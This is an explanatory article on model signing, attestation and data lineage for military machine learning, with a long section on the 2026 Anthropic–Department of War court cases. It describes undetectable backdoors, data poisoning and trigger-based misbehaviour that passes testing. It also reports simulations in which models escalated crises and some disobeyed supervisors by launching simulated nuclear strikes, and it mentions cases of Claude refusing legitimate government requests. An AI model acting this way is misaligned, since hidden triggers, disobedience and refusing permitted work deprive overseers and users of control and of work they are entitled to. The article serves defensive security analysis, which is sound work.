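# Model Attestation and Training-Data Lineage for Military Machine Learning

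## What has to be certified, and against whom

Model attestation is the practice of showing that the machine-learning model running on a machine is the one its owner approved. Training-data lineage is the record of where training data came from, how people processed it, and which model they trained on it. Armed forces need both because they increasingly buy models they did not build and deploy them where they are hard to inspect again. The Help Net Security article *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes contractors whose systems task drones automatically and propose strikes to soldiers. Several work with AI companies: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

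The buyer of a trained model receives mostly weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, along with an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them) and the code that runs it. An engineer can read a disputed line of source code and say what it does, but nobody can reliably do that for one weight among billions.

Two invented models serve as examples. The first, an image detector carried by a drone, marks vehicles in video. It has 25 million weights of 4 bytes each, so its weights file is 100 MB. The drone's camera delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 ms for each frame. The second, a language model at a headquarters, summarises reports. It has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, 140 GB in all, and runs on a guarded server with mains power.

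### Five questions in one

"Is this model genuine?" sounds like a single question but runs together five:

1. Is the file the approved one?
2. Is that file what is running?
3. Did the running model produce this output?
4. Did the maker train it on the stated data?
5. Does it behave safely?

The model in storage, the model in memory and the model that produced a given output can differ. A drone's disk may hold the approved detector while an altered copy runs in memory. A headquarters server may be running the approved language model while the summary on an officer's screen came from a cheaper model behind the same network address. For that last case, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "inference card", a record that ties one output to one input and one model.

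A model's training data is harder to check than a conventional program's source code. An auditor who doubts a conventional program can sometimes rebuild it from source and compare the result with what the supplier shipped. But running the same training script twice on the same data often produces slightly different weights, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists this non-determinism among the reasons conventional supply-chain defences fall short for AI. Another reason is that a model often combines a base model from one company, adjustments from a second, and datasets from a third.

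So the maker has to keep records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what those records would contain: identifiers and versions of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the training code, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of hardware, and the logs of the run. Binding such a list to a particular model shows which model the maker was describing, but not whether the list is true.

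The first four questions concern a model's identity and history, and answering them does not answer the fifth. Help Net Security reports a study that put five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude-2, in the role of national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree. In a later study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often any current system fails, but they show that a model can misbehave without anyone swapping its files.

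The gap is wider when there is an attacker. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant one by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored network from one trained honestly with the same algorithm and data, even if the examiner sees both the network and the random numbers. The data record can therefore be accurate even though the model contains a backdoor. Recording the random seed would help only if someone other than the trainer had drawn it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models and to networks whose maker has scrambled their description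 without changing what they compute. Neither paper is evidence that a trainer has done this to a fielded system.

Evidence about behaviour therefore has to come from elsewhere, mostly from testing. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) sets out ten levels of development, from first principles to monitoring in service, with a review and tests at each. It also asks developers to start version control early and to cover code, models and datasets. The model's identity matters here because a month of trials on version 12 of the detector is evidence about the drone overhead only if the drone is running version 12.

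### Digest, signature, root of trust, attestation

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short, fixed-length value called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits for both the 100 MB detector and the 140 GB language model. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that finding a file that matches a given digest, or two files that share one, is computationally infeasible. An attacker therefore cannot realistically build a malicious weights file that has the approved file's digest.

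A small example shows how sensitive the digest is. Computers store the characters "2" and "3" as bytes that differ in one bit. Their SHA-256 digests begin:

| Input | First 32 bits of the digest, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |

Nineteen of those 32 bits differ, about as many as one would expect between two unrelated numbers. The detector's file holds 800 million bits. Suppose somebody flips the last bit of a single weight, changing it from 0.5 to about 0.50000006. The detector will almost certainly mark the same vehicles as before, but the file's digest will be completely different. A change that stopped the detector from recognizing vehicles would produce the same kind of mismatch, because comparing digests shows only whether two files are identical, not how much a difference matters.

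A digest stored beside the file is weak protection, since an intruder who can replace one can replace both. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signatory computes the file's digest and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to make the signature. The recipient computes the digest again and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. After the one-bit change, the new digest no longer matches the old signature, so the check fails. The intruder can compute the new digest but cannot sign it without the private key. The protection therefore depends on keeping that key secret, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023).

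A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it covers only what the signatory included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines a common practice in which publishers sign the weights but leave out the templates, the small files that wrap a user's request before the model receives it. An attacker can then change how the model is used without changing anything that was signed. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it when the model runs, stops that attack by construction. Certification should therefore cover the whole release.

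Legitimate changes to a model also invalidate its signature. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, which produces a new file with a new digest. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) refers to this mismatch between the signed file and the one that runs. Unless someone approves and signs the quantised version, the military will be running an uncertified model.

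An attacker who controls the drone's software could replace the program that verifies signatures with one that always reports success. A second program could verify the first, but then something must verify the second. This chain of checks ends at a root of trust, which one definition in NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry calls "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Designers usually put it in a chip holding a secret key because, as NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page explains, malware cannot tamper with functions built into hardware. They still have to assume that the chip is trustworthy, and a microelectronics paper from NDIA, a US defence industry association, starts from the risk that someone counterfeits or maliciously modifies the hardware on its way to the buyer.

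Attestation uses a root of trust to report on a machine to somebody elsewhere. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the standard vocabulary: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the verdict. For the drone the sequence might go like this:

- Code in read-only memory computes the digest of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, before running it.
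- The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the detector's program and weights.
- The chip signs the collected digests, along with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can replay last week's report.
- The verifier, a server at the base, checks that the chip's key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the digests with the approved ones.
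- The ground station, as relying party, releases the mission plan only if the verdict is good.

Some processors can produce such a report for an isolated area inside them, called a trusted execution environment. In the sequence above, the report describes what the drone loaded. It gives evidence about later changes in memory only if something keeps measuring or protecting that memory.

### Who might interfere

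Signatures work best against a network intruder, who can reach files in transit or on a server but does not hold the maker's private key. An intruder who gets as far as the running machine would instead target the copy in memory, which has already passed the file check.

A malicious insider at the supplier may hold the signing key, or may work on the training run and have a colleague sign the resulting model in good faith. Either way, the buyer receives a bad model with a valid signature. Requiring a second signature from an independent party would make it harder for one person to swap the model, but it would do little about a hidden backdoor, because the independent party would be signing the same poisoned model.

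An attacker can influence a model without access to its supplier. Poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves, and an attacker can do this by publishing text or images where a developer is likely to collect them. The model can then be poisoned even if the developer records the source correctly, signs the record honestly, and trains exactly as stated.

An enemy who captures a device has time, tools and no guard to avoid. He can copy the weights and search for camouflage that the detector misses. If he can extract the secret key from the chip, he can also sign false reports on his own computer. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, which is a reason for a verifier to trust specific devices rather than everything a manufacturer has made. If each drone has its own key, the base can stop accepting reports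 from the lost one. If the whole fleet shares a key, the base can't reject reports signed with it without rejecting those from every other drone.

### What military use adds

Commercial attestation tends to assume a working connection. In one arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the attester obtains a verdict from the verifier and carries it like a passport, and an unreachable verifier is one of three ways the process can fail. A drone under jamming may be out of contact for its whole flight. It can carry a verdict issued before take-off, which grows stale, or it can carry the verifier on board, since the architecture allows one machine to perform several roles. An on-board verifier needs no network, but it will be captured if the aircraft is, and it will not receive notice that the base has withdrawn approval from a model.

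A weapon can outlast the cryptography installed in it, particularly if the manufacturer fixed the public key or the signature method in hardware. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would threaten the signature schemes now in common use. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page records that in August 2024 the US government approved two standards designed to resist them. A buyer who expects to fly a drone for twenty years has to ask now whether its root of trust can accept a new scheme.

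Secrecy limits outside checking. Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, offers a service that measures a model and signs the result, but the maker has to send the model in. Duddu and colleagues point out that this cannot establish properties of sensitive datasets which the maker may not disclose. Classified imagery is one example. An outsider can hold the digest of a classified dataset and later confirm that the military is still referring to the same files, without learning what they contain. The outsider must rely on someone with clearance to verify the contents and where they came from. Running the training inside attested hardware doesn't remove this reliance. In Duddu and colleagues' scheme, a trusted certifier still issues the certificates of data provenance.

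Checks on the drone also have a deadline, because its next frame arrives after 33 ms whether or not they have finished. A bank can hold a payment for a second while it waits for a check.

### Load-time and per-inference cost

A load-time delay occurs once, when the machine loads or updates the model, while a per-inference delay recurs each time the model processes an input. If checking takes time *L* at loading and *p* per input, the average delay per input over *N* inputs is *L/N + p*, which approaches *p* as *N* grows.

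Hashing the weights adds to load time in proportion to file size. At an assumed 1 GB a second, it takes 0.1 seconds for the detector and 140 seconds for the language model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that this linear growth makes hashing on ordinary processors impractical at every stage of a large model's life, because each round of fine-tuning (further training), quantisation or pruning (removing weights) requires a new measurement and a new signature.

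On the drone, a hash that takes 0.1 seconds before take-off is a negligible delay, averaging about 0.003 ms a frame over a 20-minute flight of 36,000 frames. Repeating it for every frame would take three times the 33 ms allowed per frame. Even a 5 ms check is too long if the detector already needs 30 ms. Every frame has to meet the limit, so a low average is not enough. If the system restarts in mid-flight, the drone also cannot detect anything during the load-time check.

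The headquarters can tolerate longer delays. A 140-second delay at restart is acceptable for a server that restarts once a month, though perhaps not during an attack that has just cut its power. An officer who waits ten seconds for a summary will not notice another 5 ms, but a check that added an hour to each answer would be too slow.

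## The court dispute over whether Anthropic could alter Claude on Pentagon systems

In 2026 two US federal courts considered whether Anthropic might interfere with its language model, Claude, after the US military had come to depend on it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, versions of the model for national-security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Department wanted the right to use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

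Much of the litigation concerns free speech and procurement procedure. The case matters here because the Department defended the designation partly with claims about the model's integrity, and Anthropic answered with evidence about how the Department runs Claude. The fullest public account of these claims and the evidence is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In that order, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

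### The memorandum and the declaration

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He warned that the model might "drift", or degrade, as Anthropic introduced new data. He also wrote that the Department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

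Michael did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this. The California court found nothing in the government's record that described, even in outline, a technical means of reaching Claude during an operation.

Some of the control he objected to was contractual. In the memorandum he accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception for a forbidden use. A commander could reasonably object to waiting for that call. If the Department had gone ahead without calling, it would have broken a contract, but the software would not have stopped it. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Department's systems and could not directly see what the Department did with the model.

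That last point comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which was the company's main technical evidence. As Judge Lin summarises it, he made these claims:

- Anthropic hands the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. After that it cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down, and it cannot see the prompts.
- A deployed model is static. It does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
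- Before a new model goes into service, cloud providers and the Department test its security and its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of baseline models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation.
- Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour.

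The government offered no evidence against this account, so Judge Lin called it unrebutted. That does not mean an independent engineer had inspected the machines. The government's silence is still some evidence for the account, because the Department and its contractors run those machines and were better placed than anyone to find a hidden connection. Michael had mentioned an audit of existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended software intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found wrongdoing.

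If Ramasamy is right, drift as Michael described it cannot happen to a deployed Claude, since Anthropic has no way to feed new data into a static model. Engineers more often use "drift" to mean that the conditions in which an unchanged model is used have come to differ from its training data. For example, a vehicle detector trained on summer imagery may do badly over snow, even though its weights and their digest are unchanged. Claude Gov could drift in this sense, but Anthropic would not be causing it, and the remedy would be to keep testing the model in service.

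Judge Lin's statement of the facts does not mention a cryptographic digest, a digital signature on the model or a hardware attestation. The other assurances it describes include a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Department granted Anthropic after 18 months of vetting, and Claude's June 2025 authorization under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Neither shows which weights are in a given machine's memory. The Department or its cloud providers may routinely compute digests, but the court's stated basis for finding that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude is a declaration from one of the company's own employees and the government's failure to contradict it. The behavioural tests address the separate question of whether a new model was fit to deploy.

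### From the running model to the next version

The government's argument changed within weeks. On 17 March, opposing Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, dated 24 March, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the time both sides asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Its lawyers wrote that the Department's "true concern" was that Anthropic could secretly change the model's behaviour in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements, rather than that it could access a deployed model in real time.

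Judge Lin treated the change as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. She had other grounds for that conclusion. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" on new contract language. The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and those talks are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

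A more charitable reading of the change is that the Department dropped the part of its case that Ramasamy had answered and kept the part he had not. Michael's original memorandum already mentioned new data, hidden biases and backdoors, so the concern about future versions was there from the start. This reading covers only the technical argument and does not explain the March email.

The two accusations differ in the access Anthropic would need. To alter a running model, it would need a way into the Department's systems after the model had been approved. It could deliver a poisoned update without that access by tampering with the model on its own computers during training, because the Department would install the update itself.

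### What comparing digests could settle

Comparing digests would have been a good way to address the fear of tampering. Suppose the 140 GB language model at headquarters came from a supplier the military had stopped trusting. On the day it accepted the model, the military would compute a digest of every file in the release and store the list where the supplier could not reach it. At each restart it would compute the digests again and compare them with the list, which takes about 140 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The comparison would reveal any change the supplier had made to the stored files, so the military would not need to take the supplier's word that they were unchanged.

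Whoever holds Claude's weights could run the same check. A contractor or cloud provider that holds them could report the digest without giving the Department the file. The list would also have to cover the surrounding software, because replacing Claude Gov's passive monitor with one that blocked answers would not change the weights.

The check misses tampering done in memory, and it does little to show whether a supplier can shut the model off. If the program needed permission from the supplier's server to start, it would not run without that permission, even if every file matched its approved digest. To rule out such a dependency, an engineer would have to read the code and run the system with the outside connection cut.

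Against a poisoned update the comparison fails for a simpler reason. Every new version of Claude is a new model, so its digest differs from the old one whether or not Anthropic trained it honestly:

| What happens | Result of the digest check |
|---|---|
| Nobody touches the installed file | Matches the approved digest |
| The supplier alters the installed file | Does not match |
| The supplier delivers an honest new version | New digest, which the military approves after testing |
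| The supplier delivers a poisoned new version that passes the tests | New digest, which the military approves after testing |

The last two rows are identical. A signature would not distinguish the two versions either, since the supplier would sign both with the same valid key. The digest can still tie the test results to a specific file, so that the supplier cannot submit a clean model for testing and then deliver a different one.

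Everything else depends on the tests, which find some faults much more easily than others. If a model refuses one in every hundred requests for help with targeting, an evaluator who tries 1,000 such requests will almost certainly see a refusal. But a model might misbehave only when a trigger appears, and one realistic prompt in a million might contain that trigger. An evaluator who tries 10,000 prompts would then have about a 1% chance of encountering it, so a poisoned model can pass a long and honest evaluation.

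Judge Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that existing tests were enough to find any vulnerabilities the company introduced. That was a reasonable way to decide the case, because she was ruling on whether the Department had supported its claim. But the lack of a rebuttal does not establish that the tests would find a backdoor, and the mathematical results on undetectable backdoors described earlier are a reason to doubt that they would.

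She had two further answers to the fear of a bad update. First, the Department did not contest that it controls when a new Claude model goes into service, so it can keep the old version for as long as testing takes. This protects the military, although it will be running an older model in the meantime. Second, she said that many vendors of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. This helped Anthropic's legal case a good deal, but it is less reassuring to a buyer, because the Department will have the same problem with whichever supplier it chooses next.

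The remaining issue was trust. The best argument for the Department is that a buyer who cannot inspect the weights has to consider the supplier's motives, and Anthropic had said publicly that it did not want Claude used in certain ways. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made a related point the day after the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that the judge gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

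Judge Lin responded that open refusal is poor evidence of secret sabotage. Anthropic had stated its limits in a contract, argued for them in emails and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The government also pointed to an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. That alone does not point to sabotage. According to the ruling, the executive took no further action, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

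### Two statutes with different definitions

The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin ruled on the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

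| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final verb in the definition | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Winner | Anthropic | Department of War |

Both definitions begin with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which would not include a supplier openly arguing about contract terms. Congress had passed the section out of concern about counterfeit or malicious code, and the Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

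The D.C. Circuit majority read section 4713 more broadly. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" imply that the whole definition requires a bad motive. The majority disagreed, because people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm. It held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to decline certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they held that the definition applies regardless of Anthropic's motive. They also wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

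By then the government had given up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. "Push" may overstate the company's power, because the Department decides when to install a new version. But the majority's point still holds, since Anthropic shapes every version before the Department receives it.

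The firm adds that the majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. Judge Lin had given little weight to one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice. The refusals still show that training can cause a model to refuse legitimate government work, even when nobody intends it.

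The majority's meaning of "manipulate" covers much more than an integrity check can measure. A military could hold the exact file it approved, with a valid signature and an attestation that the file is running, and the model could still count as manipulated because its maker had trained it to refuse something. This would be true even if the maker had documented the refusal. A documented refusal is also the easiest kind for a buyer to detect, because a few hundred test prompts will reveal it.

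The Department's harder worry is a refusal that nobody anticipated. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the 19 May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every large language model, including those of the companies that accepted the Department's terms.

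### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the Department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). According to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

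On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full court, to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. They also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's protections for notice and response, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation for Anthropic's speech about AI safety.

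The argument about scope has some force for AI suppliers. Developers of large language models commonly train them to refuse some requests, and if all such training is manipulation, most of these companies meet that part of the definition. They would not be excluded automatically, because the Secretary must still determine that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The practical limit on the law would then be the Secretary's judgement about which suppliers to trust, which is close to the outcome Judge Lin refused to accept under section 3252.

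The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending then. Unless the court grants it and reaches a different result, the Department may continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on Department work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

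Michael has described the risk in terms that have little to do with tampering. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because its terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development, work that many of the Department's suppliers do.

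## Signing the weights file: OpenSSF Model Signing and hashing on the GPU

A military that stores a model's digests on the day it accepts the model can detect later changes to the files. It cannot detect a change that somebody made on the way from the supplier. A signature from the supplier covers that earlier journey. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a common format for such signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format, and a free program, model-signing, implements it. The procedure has five steps:

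1. The supplier's program computes a digest of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and any templates.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest once with the supplier's private key.
4. The supplier ships the manifest and signature as one small file beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. The recipient's program checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if everything matches.

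Suppose the drone's detector arrives as a 100 MB weights file, a settings file and a list of labels. If an attacker swaps the labels "ambulance" and "truck", a signature on only the weights would still be valid. Under OMS the check fails because the labels file no longer matches its digest in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature check fails. The same check stops the attack on unsigned templates mentioned earlier, provided the supplier included the templates in the release.

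An attacker might also add a file that the manifest does not list. Version 1.1.0 of model-signing added an option to ignore such files, according to the *Releases* notes from Sigstore, the open-source signing project behind the program. The option is useful when a folder also holds someone's notes, but a military should leave it off because the software that loads the model might read the extra file.

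The same notes record a more serious problem in version 1.0. When a check failed on the command line, the program also reported that the check had passed and returned a success code. An automatic loader relying on that code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. An easy precaution after each update to the checking program is to flip one bit in a copy of the model and confirm that the program rejects the copy.

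### Keys, certificates and public logs

The recipient needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to the supplier. The supplier can hand over a bare key directly, perhaps in person. A certificate adds a signed statement that the key belongs to a named party. If the supplier signs that statement itself, it proves little until the recipient has confirmed the certificate some other way. A certificate authority, an organisation that the recipient already trusts, can sign it instead, and a defence ministry could run its own authority.

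Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived private key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer or training job first proves its identity with a login token. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing program records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log. The certificate and a proof of the log entry travel with the model. A recipient can still check them years later, because the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

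These options behave differently on a network with no outside connection:

| Option | What the recipient must hold beforehand | Can sign offline? | Can verify offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The supplier's public key | Yes | Yes |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's own certificate | Yes, once the authority has issued it | Yes, but without news of revoked keys |
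| Public Sigstore | Sigstore's public keys and the signer's identity | No | Yes in principle, using the proof shipped with the model |
| Private Sigstore | The private service's public keys and the signer's identity | Yes, inside the closed network | Yes in principle, as above |

Another disadvantage of public Sigstore for secret work is that its log ties signing events to identities. An outsider could see how often a contractor signs something, even without access to the model. A private service avoids this, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) gives instructions for using one. But fewer people watch a private log, so an insider who runs both the login service and the log might be able to hide a bad entry.

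One workable arrangement is to check each model twice. Staff at a connected station verify the supplier's signature, test the model and then sign it with the military's own key. The drone and the headquarters server need only the military's public key to check that second signature. This would also make it easier to drop a supplier, since the station could reject its signatures without anyone updating the drones. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, favours letting a model's users set their own trust policies, because they can then react more easily when someone compromises a supplier.

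### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of these, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131.43 GB, nearly as large as the headquarters language model. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but it includes no statement from Meta about the model's training.

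NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A military should therefore obtain the certificate separately and keep it.

IBM uses Sigstore to sign all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) that it publishes on Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the IBM email address that users should expect as the signer's identity. Users need this address because anyone with an account at a supported login provider can produce a valid Sigstore signature under their own name.

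OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype in which the model repository Kaggle automatically signed models on uploaders' behalf, using the uploader's account as the identity. All three efforts concern commercial or public models, so they show that signing large models is practical but provide little evidence of how armed forces handle theirs.

### How long the check takes

The earlier estimates of 0.1 seconds for the detector and 140 seconds for the language model were based on a hashing rate of 1 GB a second. Published timings suggest that the detector estimate is too low and the language model estimate may be too high.

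Sigstore has timed an earlier version of its program on several models. Verifying an 8 KB folder took 0.6 seconds, almost all of which must be the fixed time needed to start the program and check the signature. Verifying YOLOP, a 215 MB vision model for driving, took 1 second. The detector would probably take between 0.6 and 1 second. The program verified the 14 GB language model Falcon-7B in 1.8 seconds, or about 7.8 GB a second. At that rate, the headquarters model would take 18 seconds.

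Sigstore does not specify the hardware, and few disks can deliver data that fast. If the headquarters server reads from its disk at 2 GB a second, the check will take at least 70 seconds, no matter how fast the processor hashes.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports a much slower speed. Hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the paper's stated model size of 8.6 GB, the slowest rate is about 0.33 GB a second.

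| Source of the rate | Detector, 100 MB | Language model, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of 1 GB/s | 0.1 s | 140 s |
| Slowest ordinary-processor figure in Gan and Ghodsi | 0.3 s, plus start-up | 7 minutes |
| Sigstore's timings | 0.6 to 1 s | 18 s |

The entries for the language model are extrapolations, since neither source timed a model of that size.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to speed up the check by running it on the graphics processor (GPU), where the model usually has to be loaded anyway. An ordinary hash works through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the digests in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one digest remains. The detector's weights make 12,208 blocks, and 14 rounds of pairing reduce them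 to a single digest.

Weights are usually scattered across GPU memory. The simplest version of Sentry first copies them into one contiguous block, which doubles the memory the model needs. Another version hashes them where they are. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL and was the fastest in most tests.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with a 64-core AMD processor, using models with 60 million to 1.6 billion weights. The version that hashes weights in place was 11 to 269 times faster than the AMD processor, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using the hash function SHA-3. If the 26-second figure is also for SHA-3, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special instructions to speed up, the gain was at most 30 times on the A6000 and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Signing the result took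 another 9 ms.

These measurements overstate the GPU's advantage because the baseline passes the whole model through one sequential hash. The current model-signing program can also hash a large file in pieces, so several processor cores can share the work. Sigstore's 1.8 seconds for 14 GB suggests that a well-written program without a GPU could achieve much of the speedup, although the machines and hash functions may differ. Gan and Ghodsi also did not test anything near 140 GB or a processor small enough for a drone.

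Sentry cannot simply replace the OMS check. A Merkle tree's root digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the supplier has to compute and sign the root digest in advance. Sentry's model check also covers only the weights, so the settings, labels and templates need a separate check.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, makes larger claims with less evidence. Its system also builds Merkle trees on the GPU, and it can process a model in chunks if the model does not fit in GPU memory. After an update, it would hash only the parts of the model that changed. The paper claims that this cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but its performance results section contains no measurements.

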